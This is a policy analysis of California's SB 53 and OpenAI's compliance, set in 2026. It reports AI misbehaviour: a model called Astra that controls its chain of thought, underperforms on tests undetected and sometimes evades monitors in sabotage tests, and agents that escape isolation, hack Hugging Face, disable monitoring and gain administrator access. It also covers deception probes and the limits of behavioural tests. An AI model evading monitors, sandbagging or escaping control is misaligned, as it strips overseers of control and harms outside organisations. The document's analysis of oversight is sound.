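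Some of OpenAI's firmer commitments appear only in the older Preparedness Framework. One is the clause on safeguards against misalignment at the center of the February dispute, which is not in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as requiring such safeguards. In the Astra card, OpenAI says the model's hacking ability and autonomy made these safeguards necessary even for internal use, and describes strict isolation and monitoring of all the model's work with tools.

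A broken promise of that kind might now be harder to penalize, because the clause is no longer in the document that OpenAI names as its SB 53 framework. The Attorney General might argue that the newer framework incorporates the older one, since OpenAI writes that the two "together describe" its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. The reference to the appendix supports this argument better, but it covers only the appendix.

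Having two documents also complicates revisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI changes the governance appendix, it could change a process that the SB 53 framework relies on without editing that framework, and outsiders would have to compare both documents to notice. If OpenAI redefines the High and Critical levels, readers may also no longer be able to translate them into tiers.

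The simplest remedy would be a short table in each system card showing the tier for each category and the Preparedness rating that supports it. OpenAI would need to do new work only for loss of control, for which it has no equivalent rating.

### Placing Astra in the loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI has published enough evidence for an outsider to attempt the missing rating, but the result can only be illustrative because OpenAI has not published a loss-of-control tier for Astra and has information that outsiders lack.

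Much of the evidence concerns Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's monitoring systems read this reasoning for signs of misbehavior, so a model that can control what it writes there may be harder to supervise. OpenAI reported these general findings:

- Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there.
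- When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection.
- When testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.
- OpenAI found no evidence that it hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, which may limit evasion to tasks that require little reasoning.
- In alignment tests, it was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

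Tier 1 fits some of the evidence. It allows for deception in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios", and OpenAI's most worrying findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But a Tier 1 model also lacks near-expert abilities, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity.

Tier 2 fits better in that respect. Astra also solved 78 percent of a set of real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Its evasion extended to more than one kind of test, as the Tier 2 description requires. But Astra may not meet the requirement to evade detection "reliably", because OpenAI says that it can "sometimes" evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage.

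Tier 3 seems too high. These findings don't show that Astra outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and OpenAI rated it below High in AI self-improvement. The lack of evidence for hidden reasoning also suggests that monitors would still catch some forms of misconduct. Tier 3 is still possible because OpenAI warns that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

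Tier 2 is therefore the most plausible choice, but someone with the same evidence could reasonably choose Tier 1. This is partly because each tier's description combines general ability with skill at deception, and OpenAI does not explain how to classify a model that meets only one of the two criteria. Astra might have the general ability of a Tier 2 model but not evade detection reliably enough to qualify.

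OpenAI says it treats a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and that it has sometimes assumed a model crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If it took the same approach here, the uncertainty about "reliably" would favor Tier 2, the higher tier. But OpenAI does not commit to taking this precaution in every case.

The tiers mainly describe what a model is capable of, so Astra's better behavior in alignment tests is not necessarily a reason to call it Tier 1. A model may be able to evade its monitors while rarely trying to. Good alignment would be a reason to accept the risk of a Tier 2 model. OpenAI also cautions that evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested, limits what the alignment results can show.

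Independent testing does not settle the matter either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not directly test whether Astra succeeds in evading it, and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

This uncertainty partly supports the argument that OpenAI could not yet assign a meaningful tier. But OpenAI had to judge the same risk before it released Astra. Publishing a provisional tier and explaining how it interpreted "reliably" would have shown readers how the company weighed the evidence.

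### Changes since the accusation

OpenAI has updated the Astra system card since Forlini reported the accusation on 14 September, but the change log does not mention tiers. On 22 September OpenAI corrected some health scores, added a note about updated alignment tests, and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another appendix on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

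The Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May was still the latest version in Zhu's collection in September. OpenAI could revise it to say that the tiers are for internal use only, or that it will not apply the loss-of-control tiers until it has better tests. Neither revision would settle whether OpenAI complied when it released GPT-5.6 and Astra.

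## What the Attorney General has done about complaints and incidents

As of December 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is not publicly known to have sought a penalty under SB 53 from any company. That includes OpenAI, despite the Midas Project's accusations over GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers. Bonta has sued OpenAI, but over a hacking incident and under much older laws.

### What happens to a complaint

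Anyone may send the Attorney General information about an AI company. When Attorney General Bonta's office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in the autumn, it invited people who knew about the cybersecurity incident in question or similar ones to use its online reporting page (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). A watchdog could use the same page to send a comparison of a company's framework with its system card.

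SB 53 does not require the Attorney General's office to acknowledge a watchdog's complaint, investigate it or explain a decision to drop it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties, so the watchdog cannot take over if the office does nothing. Nonprofits can still sue on other grounds. Public Citizen and other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to halt further AI development, according to Sostav, a Russian trade publication.

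In February, after the Midas Project's first accusation, a representative of the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety. Because the representative could not confirm or deny any investigation, the office's silence since then is hard to interpret. It may have looked into the accusation and found nothing, it may still be looking into it, or it may never have started, since the Midas Project is not known to have sent it a formal complaint.

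Lawyers would find some of these disputes difficult to judge alone. For example, an investigator might have to assess how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was to decide whether it needed safeguards against misalignment. Before SB 53 took effect, Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

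### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Politico reported that the attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and defines four kinds. The table shows how each definition applies to the attack.

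| Kind of incident | How it applies to the attack | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury | The agents broke into Hugging Face's production database, but there are no reports of injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | The attack was of a relevant type, but there are no reports of harm near the law's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion | No |
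| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but there are no reports of injury | No |
| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but it is unclear whether they did so by deception | Arguable |

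Under the law's definition, a loss of control must cause injury, and damage alone is not enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes the law more broadly, as generally requiring a report when loss of control leads to "injuries or damages". If an escaped model destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody, the event would not qualify as a loss of control, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophe.

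The best argument that OpenAI had to report the attack is that it involved deception. One difficulty is how the agent escaped. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) says it exploited a software vulnerability, which is more like breaking through a barrier than deceiving the person who built it. The argument would be stronger if the agents had also hidden what they were doing from OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems.

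OpenAI probably couldn't rely on the exception for tests. The company was testing the models' hacking abilities (City & State PA, 2026), and a hacking test isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's own comments would also help a prosecutor show that the attack demonstrated increased risk. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

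A later discovery fits the definition better because it is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A prosecutor would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have filed a report about it with the state, but the public would not know because such reports are confidential.

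Even when an event clearly must be reported, the 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers it. A company that monitors its agents poorly may therefore report later than one that monitors them closely, without missing the deadline. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face.

SB 53's enforcement rules may still apply to the attack, despite the reported view that it fell outside both those rules and the disclosure rules. The law also penalizes large developers that depart from their frameworks or make misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone is injured. If OpenAI promised precautions in its Frontier Governance Framework, which had been in place since May, and did not take them during the July tests, it could have violated the law even if it had no incident to report.

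### OpenAI's proposal to extend the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web, and it had not supported the bill until after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI proposed that developers monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. The Next Web reports that it defined these as behavior that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, partly to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

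The proposed definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face because it does not require anyone to be hurt. Dropping that requirement matters more than extending the law to unreleased models, because the existing definition of a critical safety incident does not depend on release. Even if California had clarified that the existing definition applies during training, the attack would still not have met the injury requirement.

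The definition also would not necessarily require OpenAI to treat it as a serious incident if an agent disabled the company's own monitors, because the agent would not be bypassing a third party's security. The proposed cybersecurity requirements might make such an event less likely.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI in February, welcomed the request. He wrote that it helps for OpenAI to say that a model can be dangerous before release, because the idea is still new to policymakers. He also found OpenAI's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved at the time. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, criticized the industry more broadly: "You can’t complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails."

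Others saw commercial motives. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit observed that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he thought the protections might be necessary anyway.

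OpenAI made a similar point about costs in 2025, when it argued for fewer state rules. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote to Newsom. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. If the new requirements had the same limit, they would not directly burden a small startup, though they could be a problem for a company just above the limit.

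The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the amendments do not appear to have passed. The two AI bills Newsom signed afterward concern audits. The shorter reporting deadline he recommended in November would not apply to an attack that does not count as an incident.

### From investigation to lawsuit

On 4 August, a coalition of attorneys general from other states told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a public letter that the company may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes. Bonta announced a formal investigation about a month later.

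That investigation was not limited to SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, says Bonta was watching whether the AI industry complied with laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He also had separate leverage over OpenAI from a binding agreement under which he approved its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

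At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. His office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, which would include SB 53, but it did not name the act in the announcement. It did say it was ready to enforce two newer AI laws, on companion chatbots and chatbot-enabled toys, when they took effect.

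OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta was not satisfied with what he received. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims:

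- **Unfair competition.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its model development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization.
- **Public nuisance.** He alleges that unsafe testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of such testing.

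Much of the case concerns events beyond Hugging Face. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's admission that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

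Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that its agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. He accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. SB 53 protects some employees who tell the state about violations or dangers, but NPR does not connect this accusation with the act.

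### The role of SB 53 in the case

The Associated Press, NPR, the Los Angeles Times and IBTimes UK do not mention SB 53 among the grounds for Bonta's suit, so he does not appear to be seeking the act's penalties. Their reports do not show whether he cites SB 53 or OpenAI's frameworks elsewhere in the 31-page complaint.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a prosecutor can use it to pursue a breach of another statute. Bonta could argue that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful partly because it violated SB 53. He could also use OpenAI's frameworks as evidence of what the company told the public. The Associated Press reports that he calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, but does not say which documents contain those promises.

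The suit therefore provides little support for either of the Midas Project's accusations. The coverage does not suggest that Bonta has taken a position on the misalignment clause in the Preparedness Framework or on the missing tiers. A court could find that OpenAI tested its models recklessly without deciding whether the company followed its SB 53 framework.

### Why a prosecutor might choose older laws

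Bonta's choice to use the Unfair Competition Law instead of SB 53 looks strange on penalties alone. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

| | SB 53 | Bonta's claims against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | Breaking one of the act's specific duties | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices; creating a public nuisance |
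| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| Other remedies sought or available | None in the act's penalty provision | Court orders to change the company's conduct, return of money or property, and surrender of profits from misconduct |

If the court treated each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies, the penalties would come to $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it found that OpenAI had misled 10,000 customers and counted each customer as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $25 million for each company.

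The other remedies may matter more to Bonta. A fine would not require OpenAI to test its models differently, but a judge could order it to monitor AI agents better and introduce other safeguards. Daniel Ho, a professor of technology law at Stanford, named this as one of two possible benefits of the suit in an interview reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026). The other was that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened.

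The older laws also suit the facts better. Under them, Bonta does not need to show that the attack meets SB 53's definition of an incident or that OpenAI broke a specific promise. He can argue that the testing itself was unfair or dangerous. At a press conference, he compared AI to cars and toys and said "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards," a general rule that SB 53 does not contain.

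A case under these laws might also be less open to a constitutional challenge. In late 2025, the AI company xAI sued Bonta to block AB 2013, another state AI transparency law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, as Simpson recounts in *xAI v. Bonta*. A company that Bonta sued under SB 53 might likewise argue that the state can't force it to publish safety information. President Trump has also signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. These are plausible reasons to rely on laws that apply to every business, but Bonta has not publicly said they are his.

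The claims under older laws also face difficulties. To decide the nuisance claim, the court must weigh the dangers of OpenAI's testing against its social value, and OpenAI could point out that companies test models partly to find such dangers before release. A public nuisance must also affect a community or a considerable number of people. The attack on Hugging Face had one main target, which may be why Bonta stresses the other incidents and the threat to power grids, hospitals and banks.

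SB 53 would be easier to enforce against a developer that failed to publish a required document. If a large developer released a frontier model without a release report, the Attorney General could establish the violation from public sources and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. He would not need to prove that anyone had been misled or endangered.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said Bonta's suit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said that since the attack, OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behavior, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

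The claim about the industry has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. If other companies took similar precautions and suffered similar failures, OpenAI could argue that its testing met the normal standard. But a widely known problem is easier to foresee, and Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He can point out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. Even if a company's competitors have the same problem, that does not excuse it for misleading the public.

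The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. OpenAI says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. According to a CyberScoop report quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state has struggled to get details even with legal powers that no watchdog has.

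No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations. A trial could make much more of OpenAI's internal record public, but Myrow points out that much of it may never come out if the two sides settle first.

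## Whether mandatory disclosure changed what developers do

Bonta's lawsuit is about how OpenAI tested its models, conduct of the kind that supporters of SB 53 hoped to improve. A developer changes its practice when it runs different tests, adds safeguards or makes a different decision about a release, but not when it only publishes a new document about the same conduct. If Alder, the hypothetical developer with the vague promises, published its first framework in January and kept testing exactly as it had in December, it could comply fully without making its models any safer.

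There was reason to expect SB 53 to produce mostly paperwork at first. According to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI rules and cases, the Legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes much of the act as codifying what major companies "already claim to follow". But companies do not always do what they claim, so making those claims binding could still change their conduct.

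### What evidence would settle it

| Evidence | What it could show | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| The same developer's tests and safeguards before and after January 2026 | Whether conduct changed when the law took effect | Comparisons of policy texts, but no known study of conduct |
| Developers that the law covers, compared with those it does not | Whether the change is specific to companies with a legal duty | No known study |
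| A safeguard added or a release delayed because of a framework | That a written commitment affected a decision | OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, under a policy older than SB 53 |
| Internal records of why a company acted | Whether the law was the reason | Little in public; Bonta's suit could bring some out |

Zhu's study of revisions comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. It found that companies were slightly less open about their changes after SB 53 took effect than before. The samples are too small to attribute the decline to the law, and the study measures openness about revisions rather than how safely companies act. Counting safety tests would not isolate the law's effect either, because developers with more capable models have more to test whatever the law requires.

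Comparing covered with uncovered developers would help, but a clean comparison group is hard to find. *OmniCompliance-100K* reports that when the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model in late 2023, it published benchmark scores and little about safety testing. Mistral might serve as a comparison if it falls below California's thresholds, but it has to follow European rules. Startups may also copy the large companies. Brookings expects buyers and investors to start asking for risk assessments and governance procedures. That would spread the practice to firms with no duty under SB 53 and make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

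In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) called it too early to assess in detail how SB 53 and similar rules would affect risk management or actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also said it was too soon to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law had then been in effect for about a month. It has now been in effect for most of a year, but nobody is known to have published the comparisons that would show whether mandatory disclosure changed what developers do.

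### New documents and one new set of safeguards

SB 53 visibly changed developers' paperwork. In the last two weeks before it took effect, Anthropic issued a new framework and xAI issued a retitled one. The law firm ZwillGen had advised developers that they might need to overhaul their policies, make their model cards more specific and compile everything into one framework. But a new document does not necessarily mean that a developer changed its conduct. OpenAI describes its own document as an explanation of how its practices align with specific regulations.

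The clearest change was in the safeguards at the center of the February dispute. OpenAI reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex's internal work only after it was done, but by September it was isolating Astra and monitoring all the model's work with tools.

The safeguards for Astra were more than paperwork, but it is hard to credit them to SB 53. OpenAI wrote the underlying rule in April 2025, before SB 53 existed. It interpreted the rule as applying to Astra because Astra was more autonomous, so the same safeguards might have followed without any law. The attack on Hugging Face, which came between the two releases, is another possible explanation. SB 53 could have contributed by making it riskier for OpenAI to interpret the rule narrowly a second time, but no public record shows that anyone at the company reasoned this way.

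Despite The Midas Project's accusations, OpenAI had not made the specific changes the group wanted by the end of September. It had neither clarified its misalignment clause nor published risk tiers for Astra.

A before-and-after comparison could miss the law's benefit in preserving existing disclosure practices. Anthropic praised SB 53 for this benefit, saying it ensures that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments to transparency. If competition would otherwise have led developers to publish less in 2026 than in 2025, no change between those years would be a success for the law. Anthropic's decision to drop its voluntary pledge to pause makes such a decline plausible, although the pledge concerned development, not disclosure.

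### Whether companies now promise less

SB 53 could also make developers' practices worse. It gives companies such as Birch a legal reason to replace specific promises with vague ones. If engineers had treated an old promise as binding, removing it could affect the next release.

Several events in 2026 fit this prediction. xAI deleted its numerical limit on dishonest answers. OpenAI left the disputed misalignment clause out of the document it now names as its SB 53 framework. Anthropic put its legal commitments in one document and its account of best practice in another, where a broken promise carries less legal risk.

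Each event has another possible explanation. xAI gave no public reason that Zhu could find. OpenAI also wrote its framework for European regulators, and it still applied the missing safeguard to Astra. Anthropic did not cite liability in California among its reasons for rewriting its voluntary policy. Developers also dropped commitments from their voluntary policies before 2026, so a weakened policy is not by itself evidence that the law caused the change.

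Some companies have promised more than SB 53 requires. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both promised a changelog within 30 days of a material update.

SB 53's fines may also be too small to explain why a company would rewrite its safety policy. Mowshowitz doubted that they would delay a release by even a day, and if he is right, they give companies little reason to change a policy either. Companies may worry more about the publicity of a violation, or about a prosecutor using a broken promise in a larger case under the Unfair Competition Law. Still, a small penalty might affect the wording of a promise without affecting the release date, because deleting a sentence is much cheaper than delaying a model.

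### Other pressures in the same year

Even if developers clearly changed their practices during 2026, the change could have several causes. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. For the most advanced models, the code covers evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security and the reporting of serious incidents, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company that sells in both California and the EU has to do much of this work for the EU anyway.

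Differences between SB 53 and the European code give some clues about which one shaped a document. OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it, so that part probably comes from Europe. The changelog promise seems to draw on both, since the European code asks for a changelog and the 30-day deadline matches California's. SB 53's protections for employees and its summaries of internal-use risk could offer a better test of California's influence, but the public can't see the summaries or most of what employees report.

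The incidents of 2026 also put pressure on developers, separately from the law. OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had infiltrated three outside organizations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts. A developer that improved its isolation of test models that autumn had an obvious reason to do so apart from SB 53. OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 only after the attack. When Newsom ordered a review of the law in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he also cited recent events, namely AI agents defeating security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products.

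### The case for disclosure as a first step

Some supporters of SB 53 don't expect it to change developers' conduct directly. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers see the act mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and they expect government bodies to check what companies claim. On this view, a framework that merely records existing practice is still useful, because the state can compare companies and find out which precautions work. The writers don't think the law is sufficient, and they want California to build its capacity for evaluation, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research.

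The group had close ties to the people it was advising and to the industry. One of its writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The Carnegie report lists these moves and says all three people finished their work on the report before moving.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* likewise prefers SB 53 to the vetoed SB 1047, but says the law's value will depend on how the state carries it out.

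The state has done little public verification so far. Under SB 53, officials can read companies' documents but have no routine right to inspect their tests. Newsom proposed changes to the law before the first annual summary of incident reports, which is due in 2027. An attack that OpenAI itself disclosed did the most to prompt his proposal.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom convened after his 2024 veto, inspired SB 53 and based its recommendations on an ethos of "trust but verify." The experts also wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient," citing tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes that passage in its criticism of the law.

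### "Disclosure of intentions"

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is harsher. It rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale, and the act does not reach the top level on any of them.

| Rating | Principles |
|---|---|
| Partial | Security, transparency, cooperation |
| Vague | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centered design, reliability |
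| Absent | Data stewardship, explainability |

The analysis criticizes the act for lacking a power to prohibit releases, a mandatory independent audit and a dedicated regulator. It concludes that real safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

That phrase fits the frameworks better than the release reports, in which large developers must summarize the results of assessments they have already done. It also leaves out the duty to follow the framework, which makes a developer's stated intentions binding. Critics are right that nobody has to verify any of this. But the ratings concern the text of the law, and its effect on behavior also depends on enforcement and on whether companies fear embarrassment. Some of the gaps, such as the lack of rules on training data, also fall outside the catastrophic risks that the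 act addresses.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project takes a position between these two. He regards the act's requirements as minimal, but his organization has used them to make accusations that a voluntary policy could not support. Critics can now allege that a company broke state law as well as a promise, and the company has to consider how a prosecutor would interpret its answer. This changes how companies are held accountable, even if their tests and safeguards stayed the same.

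### Tests that can't prove an absence

Verification has technical limits as well as legal ones. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators increasingly want evidence of things that ordinary safety tests cannot establish. Most tests are behavioral, meaning the tester gives the model tasks and observes what it does. These tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during the test can produce the same record as a model without one.

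The researchers compare the model access implicitly needed for each law's evidence with the access independent testers routinely get, and call the difference the "audit gap". Of the seven sets of rules they examine most closely, SB 53 is the only one they rate as requiring access that testers do not currently have at scale.

That rating depends heavily on judgment, as Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge. They list the same kinds of accepted evidence for SB 53 as for the EU's AI Act, behavioral tests and documentation, yet rate SB 53 worse. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and summarize its assessments, not to prove that a model is free of hidden objectives. An honest company can do this while admitting what its tests can't show. OpenAI did something like this when it cautioned that Astra's awareness of being tested limited the alignment results. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish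 what satisfies the law from what a verifier can check, and their argument is about the second. They are less careful when they write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, since SB 53 has penalties of its own, including for false statements, as the National Law Review explains.

A company could change its practice in response to SB 53 by running twice as many behavioral tests, yet still know little more about whether its model is hiding something. Seth and Sankarapu think commercial and political pressure already favors such tests because they are quick and manageable. A law that accepts the results as evidence could reinforce companies' reliance on them.

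They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether, for example, it is being deceptive. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. At those rates, if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms.

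Under their proposal, a developer would make a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed instructions for making a bioweapon. It would support the claim with three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that detects when a request falls under the claim;
- an experiment that identifies which internal components cause the refusal;
- a comparison showing that the relevant mechanism emerged during safety training.

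An independent verifier would try to reproduce all three kinds of evidence in a secure computing environment and publish the result whether or not the attempt succeeded. Seth and Sankarapu consider parts of this feasible for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but they call the more demanding parts aspirational for models above 405 billion. They take seriously the objection that a probe can give a reproducible answer without measuring the property that matters, which would replace one weak assurance with another. Requiring all three kinds of evidence is meant to reduce that risk. If a trial failed, they would have governments ask developers to support narrower claims.

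### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that create a profession of AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law to register, and SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise apply for a higher status as independent verification organizations.

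The registration rules are fairly strict about independence. Auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Each report must give its scope, results and limitations, recommend remedies for any deficiencies, and describe whether the company adhered to its internal safety standards. The last requirement closely matches SB 53's duty to follow a framework.

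The state originally had until 2029 to set up the registry, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom's executive order moved the deadline up to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The state must publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. Auditors who have not registered may keep working until 2029.

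Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry can't "simply grade its own homework", but these laws still allow companies to assess themselves. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that bill's framework voluntary. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

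The main incentive to hire an auditor is legal. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified. The weaker rule avoids giving companies legal protection in exchange for a certificate, but it also gives them less reason to seek one. A critical audit could even help the plaintiff, and auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

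Wiener predicted in February that mandatory audits might return under California's next governor, but Newsom acted sooner. His September order asked experts to consider placing verification organizations in developers' offices and having them verify the developers' frameworks, release reports and risk assessments, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The recommendations he released in November would require independent testing.

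Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that will require annual audits from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites SB 315 and other state measures as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Once the audit requirement takes effect, researchers will be able to see whether companies change their frameworks or safeguards when they expect an audit. But large developers operate in both states, so an audit for Illinois could also affect their conduct in California.

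### What an auditor could see

An auditor with access to a company's records could resolve factual questions that have left watchdogs guessing.

| Dispute | What a watchdog can see | What an auditor could check | What could remain unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
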